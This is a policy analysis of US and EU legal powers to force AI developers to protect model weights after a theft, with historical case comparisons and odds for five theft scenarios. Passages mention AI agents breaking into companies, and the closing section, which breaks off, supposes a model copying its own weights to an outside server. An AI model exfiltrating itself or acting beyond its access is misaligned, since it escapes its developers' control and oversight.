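The government's power to prioritise its orders under the Defense Production Act could do a little more. The Pentagon could place a priority order for a securely hosted model and write the protections into the contract, or move a developer's order for security equipment to the front of a supplier's queue. A company that wilfully refused a priority order would risk a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison for those responsible. But the Act was written to get goods and services produced, and an order that only told a company to secure its own property would be easy to challenge. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President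 Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no law authorised the seizure.

Officials can also use the DPA as a threat. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* relays a Washington Post report that Pentagon leaders discussed using the law in November 2026 to press Nvidia to reinstate Jensen Huang. An unnamed administration official said the government could force the company to shift production to military projects, while an unnamed Pentagon official denied that the conversations had happened. The law offers no clear way to install a chief executive, so if the report is accurate, the law was useful for the trouble it could cause Nvidia.

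The Defense Production Act was probably in force in early December 2026, but the evidence is indirect. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least two lapses in the last forty years, the most recent in October and November 2025. The defence authorisation act for 2026 then moved the expiry date to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

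Three weeks after that date, Trump invoked the act to support oil production and refining, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Congress had therefore probably extended it, perhaps in the stopgap funding law of 2 September. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* says funding under that law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, runs only to 11 December. If the DPA has the same deadline, it could lapse again soon. A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would extend the sunset date by five years.

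One useful provision, which does not expire, lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence under government supervision, with some protection from antitrust claims. AI developers might want this protection, since the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that they are asking Congress for an antitrust exemption to cooperate against theft and distillation. The institute would grant the exemption only to companies that agreed to release capable open-weight models regularly.

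### Supply-chain risk designation

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how the government can punish an AI developer by refusing to buy from it. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designations in early March were narrower. They relied on a law that lets the Defense Secretary exclude a supplier from the military's most sensitive computer systems and another that covers federal purchases of information technology more widely.

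Congress intended these laws for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on government systems. The government said it designated Anthropic because the company refused certain military uses of its models. Anthropic sued in two courts, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the designation covering sensitive military systems, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its speech. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case.

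A weight theft would fit the purpose of these laws better than a contract dispute did. An intruder who could copy a model might also have been able to alter it, and anyone with the weights can study them for ways to manipulate the version the government uses. Officials could act within days. But under the law on sensitive military systems, the Defense Secretary must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and a developer could argue that the government should first help it repair its security.

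A designation removes a customer but does not order the developer to do anything. The developer may decide to improve its security to win that customer back. A designation would also cut the military off from the model when a rival might be using a stolen copy.

### Defence contract terms

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to develop a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it acquires, including the weights, and to put the framework into its contracts. The framework must cover insider threats, theft and tampering, and it can build on existing schemes such as the Pentagon's certification programme for contractors. Congress asked for a progress report by June 2026 but set no firm deadline for completing the framework.

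After a theft, the Pentagon could issue the contract terms as an interim rule. It did this with its cyber requirements in 2015, though it gave contractors more than two years to comply. A developer would have weak grounds for objecting, since the government may generally choose the terms on which it buys. But the terms would probably cover only the models that the developer supplies to the Pentagon, not the experimental ones it keeps to itself.

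The next defence authorisation act could change these terms. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) listed AI and cybersecurity among the main points for negotiation in late October. The House had passed its version in July, but the Senate had failed to bring its own to the floor. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act 65 years in a row, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that could not pass alone.

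### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC has long treated poor data security as an unfair or deceptive business practice. A federal appeals court upheld that approach in 2015 in a case against the hotel company Wyndham. FTC settlements often require a security programme and outside assessments for 20 years, which is more than most of the other legal powers could produce.

However, the legal test for unfair practices fits weight theft poorly, because the practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. Theft of customer records easily meets that test, but the immediate victim of a weight theft is the developer. The FTC might do better by arguing that the company deceived customers about its security, but it would need to identify a specific false claim. A developer that openly admits it cannot stop the best state hackers would not have made such a claim.

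A company could face a deception case if it falsely told customers it had kept its promises under the White House accord. At a meeting on 3 December 2026, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

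An FTC case usually takes months or years and binds only one company. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an FTC order against the medical laboratory LabMD because the order required reasonable security without specifying what the company had to do. The FTC would therefore need to know which protections to require of an AI developer.

### Designation as critical infrastructure

The federal government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, communications and information technology. The president could name frontier AI as a new sector, or the Department of Homeland Security could make it part of an existing one, as it did with election systems in January 2017. That change mainly gave state officials priority for voluntary help such as security checks, although they had worried about a federal takeover.

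A designation for AI would likewise give developers a lead agency and better access to government advice, but it would not create a power to give them orders. Officials could announce it quickly, and it might later bring AI companies more clearly under CISA's unfinished rule on reporting cyber incidents. The legal definition depends on the harm that would result if a system stopped working or were destroyed. Copying weights leaves the original service running, so a theft alone would be little evidence of whether AI meets the definition.

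Even voluntary information sharing has an uncertain future. A 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share details of cyber threats with each other and the government. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Congress had extended it only to 11 December 2026.

| Power | Trigger | Earliest effect | What a developer might have to do | Main gap |
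|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Sending weights abroad or giving foreigners access | Same day | Get a licence and meet its conditions | Weights held in the US by Americans |
| IEEPA | National emergency with a foreign source | Days | Stop dealing with named foreigners | Security inside the company |
| DPA | National defence need | Days for an order, months for reports | Report its protections or fill priority orders | No clear power to set security rules |
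| Supply-chain designation | Risk of sabotage or spying through a supplier | Days | Nothing directly; it loses government sales | Companies that do not need those sales |
| Defence contract terms | A contract | Months | Meet security terms | Models the Pentagon does not buy |
| FTC enforcement | Consumer injury or deception | Months or years | Follow a security order | Harm that falls only on the developer |
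| Critical infrastructure designation | Severe harm if the system failed | Days or weeks | Nothing directly | No power to give orders |

Only export licences, contract terms and an FTC order could make a developer change how it guards its weights, and none of them would necessarily apply after a quiet theft. Export licences depend on a foreign employee or destination, contract terms on a Pentagon purchase, and an FTC order on an injured or deceived customer.

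### Calls for the president to do more

Some specialists want the president to use his powers before a theft. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 30 November 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. It addresses its proposals to the president, who could act sooner than a divided Congress. Feldman, a Yale law student, planned to spend a summer on OpenAI's legal policy team, according to the Just Security biography *Tal Feldman*.

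*After Mythos*, from the research institute IAPS, similarly recommends protecting weights as strategic assets against theft and sabotage. It also calls for the government to share more information with companies and build its own expertise.

Treating security as a public responsibility would not settle who pays for it or who makes the decisions. The government could lend companies counterintelligence staff and share threat reports without a new law. To inspect companies and fine those with inadequate security, it would need authority under one of the statutes above or a new law from Congress.

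Trump has so far preferred arrangements that do not depend on a statute. His June executive order on frontier models sets up a voluntary review. Slaughter and May report that he cut the government's pre-release access period from 90 days to 30 after industry complaints. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking and judicial review. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and points out that outsiders did not know which models its unpublished framework covered.

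*How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, supported the June export order and praised Trump for acting decisively when his only instrument was "an off switch". But it also complained that the licensing regime had no statute, published standard or appeal process. This informal approach gives companies little protection from arbitrary treatment and gives the public no way to check that the companies' security has improved.

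### When courts reject a stretched statute

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried a similar shortcut for water systems. States inspect these systems every few years under the Safe Drinking Water Act, looking at equipment such as pumps and treatment controls. In March 2023 the EPA issued a memorandum telling states that these inspections must also cover cybersecurity. It argued that the memorandum only interpreted existing rules, so it took no public comments before the memorandum took effect.

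Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the memorandum in court, joined by two water industry associations. They argued that the EPA had created a new duty without following the required procedure, and that Congress had already dealt with water systems' cyber security in a 2018 law. That law requires systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their own risks and certify that they have done so. In July 2023 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit stayed the memorandum while it considered the case. The EPA withdrew the memorandum in October, before the court ruled on the merits.

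The EPA then enforced the narrower 2018 law. In May 2024 it warned that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since the previous September had violated basic requirements of that law, and that some had never changed default passwords. The EPA had been right about the danger, but seven months of work on the memorandum produced no lasting duty. The FCC's ruling on telephone networks didn't last either, although in that case the agency itself reversed the ruling after an election.

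The Supreme Court gave a broader warning in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, holding by six votes to three on 20 February 2026 that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power under the statute to "regulate" imports, but Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that this did not include the power to tax. He and two other justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency or president needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance. The three liberal justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

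The tariff ruling does not affect sanctions, because IEEPA plainly allows the president to block transactions. It would matter if he used the act's general wording to impose security rules on American developers, though the comparison with tariffs is inexact because such rules would cost far less and would not be a tax. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, and the government would probably repeat that argument after a theft by a foreign state.

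In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025), two researchers at AI safety organisations, conclude that the doctrine would require Congress to pass new legislation before an agency could run a licensing system for AI models. They also worry that the usual rulemaking would be too slow for the pace of AI. Their conclusion about legislation is stronger for a licence to release any model than for a short list of protections that a few companies must adopt. A court might accept such a list from an agency with a real security mission, as one accepted the TSA's cyber rules for airports.

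Timing would also favour the government. The Eighth Circuit took about three months to stop the EPA's memorandum, while Commerce withdrew its June order against Anthropic within 18 days. A developer publicly criticised for losing its weights might comply without suing, even if it expected to win.

### Free speech and fair procedure

A developer could also object that weights are speech, which the First Amendment protects. In the main precedent, from the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. Lower courts accepted that source code, which programmers read and write, can express ideas. Mark and Scher argue that this protection probably extends to a model's algorithms but not to its weights, because weights are closer to object code, the instructions that only a machine reads. They acknowledge that the issue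 is unsettled, partly because the Supreme Court never heard Bernstein's case.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, also finds it unclear whether weights are speech. He recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway, which would make the system more likely to survive however the courts decide that question.

The free speech objection is much stronger against a ban on publishing weights than against a duty to guard them. A company that keeps its weights secret cannot easily claim that a security rule restricts its speech. A government order to classify AI research would be harder to defend. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat it as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

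Due process is a more realistic objection to a hasty order. It requires the government to follow fair procedures before taking away something a person or company is entitled to. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that Ralls should have had notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply, even though the case involved national security.

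Due process does not always require a hearing before the government acts. Since a 1908 case about food unfit to eat, the Supreme Court has let officials act immediately in an emergency and hear the owner later. A government that ordered a developer to isolate its weights after a theft could probably rely on that principle if it offered a prompt hearing afterwards. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic did not offer one. Mark and Scher consider due process a small risk for a well-designed approval system, but advise lawmakers to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

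### Reporting duties in the states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or alteration. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company could comply by accurately describing modest measures and carrying them out.

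California's SB 53 requires a developer to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their removal, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Quiet copying by a foreign intelligence service would almost never meet that condition at the time. If a theft did qualify, the developer would have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people were in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

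New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered weight theft that clearly raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law close to California's, and the final text appears to share California's requirement that the theft cause injury. New York's reporting deadline is shorter, at 72 hours, and repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million. Illinois also has a law due to take effect in January 2027.

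The federal government has tried to weaken state AI laws without a statute that overrides them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and a policy statement the FTC proposed in July 2026. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state law. Colorado rewrote its AI law in May before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department, so lawsuits may change state policy even before courts test the government's legal theory.

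States could also tighten their laws after a theft, for example by passing a short amendment to remove the injury condition. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in the November elections, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress.

### The European Union's duties

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical equipment that runs it, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties would apply to such a company after a weight theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

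The EU AI Act does not define adequate security. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail, and companies that follow it can show compliance more easily. Signatories must set a security goal that covers at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. The code also asks for an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, explicitly including the removal of model weights, even if nobody is hurt.

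| Law | Duty to protect weights | Report a theft that injures nobody? | Reporting deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow own plan | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow own plan | Apparently not | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Adequate security, with more detail in the code | Yes, for companies that follow the code | 5 days |

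OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Most leading American developers have therefore accepted a duty to tell European officials about a weight theft that they would not generally have to report to the US government. The Commission could share the information with American officials, but a developer worried about another export order might prefer to tell both at the same time.

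The EU's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. They may not apply to a model that a developer trains and keeps for its own research, such as Anthropic's Model 2, depending on how the Commission interprets the act.

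## Which kinds of weight theft would bring a mandate

Existing law gives federal officials few ways to make a developer change how it guards its weights, and each applies only in particular circumstances, such as when the developer has a foreign employee or a Pentagon contract. Whether officials would use those powers, or Congress would add new ones, depends on the kind of theft. The older crises and the two AI cases of 2026 offer some guidance because they differed in how much harm the public saw, who had the power to act, and whether anyone had already written a rule.

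### The six cases side by side

Three of the six cases take up more than one row below because one crisis could lead to rules at very different speeds. The day count runs from the incident to the government's first binding measure. For the two espionage cases it starts with the first press reports, and for the export order it starts with the models' release.

| Case | Days to first binding measure | Visible public harm | Standing authority | Text already drafted | Did it last? |
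|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 blackout | 1,618 | Yes | No | A bill and draft standards | Yes |
| Metcalf attack | About 580 | Damage, but no lost power | Yes | No | Yes |
| September 11: airports | 1 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| September 11: reactors | 167 | None at reactors | Yes | Advisories | Yes |
| September 11: chemical plants | 2,036 | None at the plants | No | A bill that never passed | Lapsed in 2023 |
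| Colonial Pipeline | 20 | Yes | Yes | Voluntary guidelines | Yes, by yearly renewal |
| Theft from defence contractors | About 1,670 | No | Only as a buyer | No | Yes |
| Salt Typhoon | About 110 | No | Disputed | No | 10 months |
| Export order on Anthropic | 3 | No | Disputed | No | 18 days |
| Break-ins by AI agents | None after 146 | To companies, not the public | No | Several bills | No rule |

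In the three fastest cases, an official could issue a binding order to identifiable companies without first asking for public comment. Nobody had that power over the grid's security in 2003 or over chemical plants in 2001, and rules for those industries took more than four years. The Pentagon could change its contracts, but it had more than 200,000 suppliers and no public pressure to hurry.

Visible harm only partly explains how quickly agencies act. The Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic before the public had suffered any harm. But agencies often left existing powers unused until there was harm or publicity. For almost twenty years before the Colonial Pipeline attack, the TSA could have ordered pipeline companies to improve their security, and FERC waited to act until the Metcalf substation attack was in the news.

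A ready draft saved time only when someone could make it binding. A bill and draft standards already existed for the grid, but its rules still took 1,618 days. The TSA could act in 20 days partly because its first directive relied on guidelines it had already published.

The measures based on clear law have lasted, except for the chemical programme, which Congress had set to expire. The two based on disputed readings of a statute lasted 18 days and ten months. Two cases are too few to prove that the disputed legal basis ended them early, especially since a change of administration also helped end the telephone ruling and Anthropic negotiated its way out of the export order.

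*Framing and governing cyber risks* (2021) coded 463 key sentences from 30 federal cyber policies issued between 1996 and 2018. The federal government imposed quite different duties on critical infrastructure, on health and financial companies, and on the rest of the digital economy. The study also pointed to existing institutions, tracing these differences to the institutions each sector already had and to early decisions, rather than to how officials described the threat. If that holds for AI, having an agency in charge would do more to produce a mandate than calling weight theft a national security emergency.

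Like the pipeline companies, AI developers are few and easy to identify, but the government's only fast power over them is the disputed one that Commerce used in June. On this evidence, a quick order after a theft is plausible, but it would probably restrict access to a model and might not last.

### Focusing events and policy windows

In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policy*, John Kingdon described three streams in policymaking that usually run separately: the problems competing for officials' attention, the solutions specialists have prepared, and politics, which includes the public mood and who holds office. When the three come together, a policy window opens briefly, and people who have been promoting a solution can get it adopted. A disaster, or what Kingdon termed a "focusing event", can open the window by pushing one problem to the front.

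In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland tested the idea of focusing events on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a potential focusing event more strictly than Kingdon does. It is sudden and fairly rare, and it does harm, or suggests future harm, to a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public also learn of it at almost the same time.

A weight theft could easily fail the last condition, because a foreign intelligence service that copies the weights may be the only party that knows. The public, by contrast, noticed the 2003 blackout immediately. As the Metcalf attack showed, a hidden event can still lead to a rule, but only if somebody makes it public.

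*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, including Birkland, 2021) reviewed why some events have more influence than others. Events have more influence when they are sudden and severe, and when the explanation for them points to a particular remedy. Existing agencies and laws also help. The review found that a single event tends not to open a policy window, and that a window becomes more likely as experience with a problem builds up. The timing of a theft therefore matters. A theft that followed the agents' break-ins and the December warning about encryption would reach officials who had already spent months hearing about AI and security.

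Attention does not always produce a law. School shootings, the review's example, dominate debate but seldom change policy. When a subject divides people, each side rushes to promote its own account of the problem. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, by contrast, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, much as the blackout revived a stalled reliability bill. The fight over AI seems to resemble both cases. Several AI bills are waiting, as oil pollution bills were before the spill, but the parties disagree about state laws and Trump rejects the premise that AI threatens catastrophe.

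DeLeo and colleagues then tested the theory on COVID-19 by comparing case numbers for several diseases with mentions in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* from 1995 to 2020. COVID-19 had a profound effect on both publications, but they concluded that it was not a classic focusing event because it unfolded slowly and experts had expected something like it. It had not produced the lessons for future outbreaks that a sudden disaster might. The same could happen if a stolen model did its damage gradually, through many small frauds and intrusions that nobody could confidently trace to it.

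Even sudden disasters may now attract less public attention. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* compared Google searches for 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the pandemic, and found significantly less interest in those during and after it. This is weak evidence about AI. The hurricanes also differed in strength, and people may have looked for news somewhere other than Google.

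### Crises that led to no rule

Examples of disasters that led to safety rules make a mandate after the next crisis look more likely than it is, because they come from a biased sample. *Robots Are Already Killing People* (2023), an essay on AI safety, gives the example of a 1905 explosion at the Grover Shoe Factory, which led to rules for steam boilers. People often claim that safety rules only come after disasters like this one. The examples are true, but anyone who starts from famous regulations and looks for the disaster behind each one will miss the disasters that changed nothing.

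A fairer test starts with the disasters. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) does this for floods, storms and other natural hazards in 85 countries. It compares how far each country's losses in 2007–2011 departed from its long-term average with changes in its disaster policies over the following years. Countries with more frequent or more severe disasters did not improve their policies more than others. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative.

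That result undercuts the general claim that disasters bring reform, but the study is weak evidence of how an agency with a specific power would treat a handful of companies. Governments scored their own progress, the scores covered broad disaster planning over several years, and a flood has no owner whom a regulator can order to fix it.

Many incidents closer to weight theft did not bring a mandate. Two west coast blackouts in 1996 led to proposals that sat in Congress until after 2003. Chinese intrusions into gas pipelines between 2011 and 2013 led only to advice, and private companies that used SolarWinds software got advice too. Congress also has not responded to cyberattacks by setting general security standards, as Inkstick's *Reframing the debate on cybersecurity regulations* complained after the Colonial directives.

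The most telling cases of inaction are the leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models, neither of which appears to have led to an American rule on guarding weights. President Biden's reporting order of October 2023, since revoked, was a response to AI in general rather than to the leaks. At least one of the leaked models was a leading one at the time, but they were far weaker than the models of 2026, so the precedent is not decisive.

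The link between a disaster and a law can also be looser than a timeline suggests. *Timescape of disaster risk governance in contemporary Japan* discusses this problem in studies that pair each law with one disaster, even though the causes of both may go back much further. The text of the grid law, for example, predated the 2003 blackout by about five years.

The selection problem matters less when comparing cases that are alike in most respects. Reactors and chemical plants faced the same fears after the same attacks, but reactors already had a regulator and got binding orders about five years sooner. The TSA had the same power during the Chinese pipeline intrusions as it had after the Colonial attack, but used it only after Colonial, which had left drivers queuing for fuel. There are few such comparisons, but they support the view that an agency needs both the authority to act quickly and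 a reason to use it.

The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, compared how disasters led, or failed to lead, to international agreements. Chernobyl produced two binding conventions within five months, while the Fukushima accident, with the same maximum severity rating, led only to a non-binding plan. The newsletter attributes success to conditions including an existing institution, clear evidence of the cause, and ready solutions. The comparison covers a small set of cases about treaties, and agreement between governments is harder to get than an order from one of them. But unclear evidence of the cause could also be a serious obstacle after a weight theft.

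### Reasons to expect a mandate and reasons for doubt

Rivalry with China is a reason to expect some response, because it is one of the few AI issues on which many Republicans and Democrats agree. But it also tends to aim that response at China. Commerce issued a rule on renting chips abroad less than three weeks after the Nvidia scandal broke. On 23 November, 25 days after the first report, it added Megaspeed and six other companies to its export blacklist, as Lau and colleagues report. Neither step required an American AI developer to protect its weights.

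The small number of frontier developers is a better reason. The government could write to all six signatories of the White House accord in an afternoon, without first defining an industry. If it had the authority to inspect them, it could probably do so with a modest staff.

Lawmakers also have legislation drafted, and some have gained influence. House Democrats elected Ted Lieu, sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, to their fourth-highest post on 18 November. He wants the bill passed before this Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would give Homeland Security 90 days to write rules, which is fast by federal standards. But it would not count theft by people as an incident, so passing it would help little in most of the cases below.

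MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a more intrusive proposal, the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer announced in September and introduced on 10 November. The NSA would have 30 days to examine a powerful model before release, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations. The recommendations could conceivably cover weight protection, but the NSA would be reviewing models for dangerous abilities.

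Some of the AI industry is willing to accept a law, unlike the chemical companies that fought Senator Corzine's bill in 2002. Anthropic has privately circulated a draft to members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft would require developers to report major safety incidents to Commerce. But the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Every other agency would lose the power to suspend a model. A quiet theft would rarely meet that test. If Congress adopted the draft, Commerce could no longer send a letter like June's and get the same result overnight.

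However, a theft may stay secret, and it doesn't interrupt service, so Fable 5's customers would notice nothing if a foreign government had a copy. No agency is responsible for protecting weights either, so none would be blamed for failing to use its powers, as the TSA might have been if it hadn't acted after the Colonial Pipeline attack.

The administration's attitude is the hardest part to judge. Trump's June executive order rules out mandatory licensing, yet his Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later. His officials seem to object to permanent rules more than to sudden orders. A veto threat therefore makes a law less likely, but a private letter imposing requirements on one company remains quite possible.

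There is more reason to doubt than to expect a mandate after a theft that causes no visible harm. Rivalry with China would push officials towards punishing the thief rather than regulating developers, and the drafted bills mostly address other dangers. A mandate becomes more likely if the theft leads to visible harm, because secrecy and the lack of any disrupted service would no longer be obstacles.

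### Five thefts

The table shows what would likely follow each of five thefts under the law as of early December 2026. An access restriction limits who may use or handle a model, while a security standard specifies how the developer should protect it.

| Theft | Who would learn of it first | Power probably used first | How soon | Likely result for developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent copy by a foreign intelligence service | Intelligence agencies | None; a private warning | Days or weeks after detection | Advice, perhaps a pledge |
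| Criminals publish the weights or demand a ransom | The developer, then the public | Criminal law against the thieves | Days | A pledge |
| Insider takes the weights to a foreign company | The employer and the FBI | Criminal law, then export controls | Often months to an arrest, then weeks | An access restriction |
| Stolen model used in a deadly or disruptive attack | The public sees the harm; investigators trace the model later | Emergency powers over the industry attacked | Days | An access restriction, then possibly a security standard |
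| Model copies its own weights out | The developer, or whoever owns the computer it reaches | Export controls | Days or weeks | A pledge or an access restriction |

The odds below are rough estimates of how likely an emergency security mandate is within six months of the government learning of the theft. Because there are so few precedents, they are useful mainly for comparing one theft with another.

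#### A silent copy by a foreign intelligence service

American agencies might discover this theft by intercepting a message or recruiting a source in the foreign government. The developer might not know until the agencies told it. The agencies would have a strong reason to keep quiet, because sanctions or a public order could reveal how they found out.

The usual reporting systems might also miss such a theft. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) shows how much the definition of an incident affects what people record. One public repository counts only events that become public, and recent regulations tend to use narrow categories of harm. California's law, for example, would not require a report of a theft that injured nobody.

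The government would most likely respond by helping developers. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, argued that developers need access to classified threat assessments and specialised security expertise, according to Gupta. Government agencies could provide both without a new law, and might ask developers for better protection in return.

A secret mandate is possible in principle. The NRC kept its 2002 requirements for reactors secret, and the TSA withheld most of its July 2021 pipeline directive. Both agencies had clear authority over the companies. Commerce could write privately to a developer and attach security conditions to licences for its foreign staff, but that power is indirect, and the developer would have done nothing unlawful.

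The chance of a mandate is probably below one in twenty, and this estimate is fairly firm. Rules for defence contractors took years to arrive even after the press reported the thefts. The main uncertainty is whether news of the theft would leak. If a credible insider described it publicly, the case would be more like Salt Typhoon, which led to a binding ruling in about four months, or like Metcalf. The odds might then rise, but only to about one in ten, because no agency today has as strong a claim to authority over AI developers as the FCC has over telephone carriers, and even the FCC's claim is disputed.

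#### Criminals who publish the weights or demand a ransom

A ransom demand would reach the developer first. The developer would have reason to tell the FBI, as Colonial Pipeline did, but at last report CISA had not finished its rule on reporting incidents and ransom payments. Paying might keep the theft out of the news for a while, but the developer could never be sure that the criminals had deleted their copies.

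Publication would be different, because anyone could download the model and journalists could test it within hours. That would meet Birkland's condition about simultaneous knowledge. Public concern would depend on what the model could do. If it were only slightly better than existing open-weight models, the story might fade as the Meta and Mistral leaks did. If it could find serious software flaws or break encryption, banks and government agencies would demand action.

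The White House could respond quickly by asking the accord's signatories to include weight protection in the minimum standards for internal controls that they have promised to set by 31 January 2027. The companies would probably agree within days, since refusing would look bad. Their pledge could reduce the pressure for binding rules, as the carriers' promises helped the FCC justify withdrawing its ruling.

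Commerce might also restrict where the other developers keep their weights and which foreigners may handle them. That would be a mandate only if the licences came with security conditions. The odds of a mandate are perhaps one in five. The prediction of a quick pledge is fairly firm, but the odds of something stronger depend heavily on the model's abilities. A second publication within a few months might have more effect than the first, if accumulated experience does make governments more likely to act.

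#### An insider who takes the weights to a foreign company

The employer's security team or the FBI would probably discover this theft, and investigators might keep it quiet for months to build a case. The public would learn of it at the arrest.

The recent cases against engineers from Google and OpenAI suggest that if an insider stole weights, the government would focus on the insider rather than the employer. Neither case led to a new security duty for employers, though neither involved weights, as far as the public knows.

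The response would be broader if a foreign company received the stolen weights. Commerce could put the company on its export blacklist within weeks, as it did with Megaspeed. It could also require licences for foreign employees of American developers to open weight files, and that rule would have a firmer legal basis than the June order. Politicians would find this easy to defend because it would respond directly to the theft in the news.

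A restriction by nationality would miss an American who sold the weights for money. A rule limiting every employee's ability to copy them would cover that case too, but no agency clearly has the power to impose one on the whole industry. An access restriction is therefore more likely than not if the thief is a foreign national, while the chance of a security mandate is about one in ten. This judgment is among the firmer ones because the government has prosecuted similar cases before and used export controls on both chips and models in 2026.

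#### A stolen model used in an attack

If attackers used a stolen model to shut down a pipeline or hospital system, the public would see the harm at once, but investigators might need weeks to connect it to the theft. They would have to identify the model and show that the attackers used a stolen copy rather than an account with the developer or an open-weight model of similar ability. Without good evidence, the developer could blame a hostile government, while security experts could blame the victim's old software.

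After an attack with a stolen model, the first binding orders would probably go to the industry that was attacked. The TSA could within days order pipeline companies to strengthen their defences, and FERC could order a new standard for the grid, but neither agency has authority over AI developers. The Colonial Pipeline attack led to rules for pipelines because a pipeline stopped. An attack with a stolen model could likewise lead to rules only for the industry it hit, which would leave the weights of other models no safer.

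If the link between the theft and the attack held up, pressure would then turn to the developers. Commerce could again require a licence for foreign access to powerful models, perhaps before the investigation finished. Congress would have several bills to draw on. It passed the aviation security law less than ten weeks after September 11, and the Democrats who take control in January already want AI legislation. Trump might not want to veto a security bill after a deadly attack, though he could prefer to issue his own order.

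If investigators quickly traced an attack that caused many deaths or a long outage to stolen weights, there would be about a 50% chance of an emergency mandate. The chance would be lower if the evidence stayed unclear. A statute that set protections directly, or let Commerce issue them at once, would count as an emergency mandate. The FRONTIER Act's present timetable would not, because its requirements go through public comment. The expectation of some binding action is fairly firm, but the estimate for a weight security standard is uncertain because no earlier case combined a theft from one industry with harm in another.

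#### A model that copies its own weights out

A model could copy its own weights to an outside server without a human thief. Its developer might notice the transfer, or the server's owner might, as when Hugging Face announced July's attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

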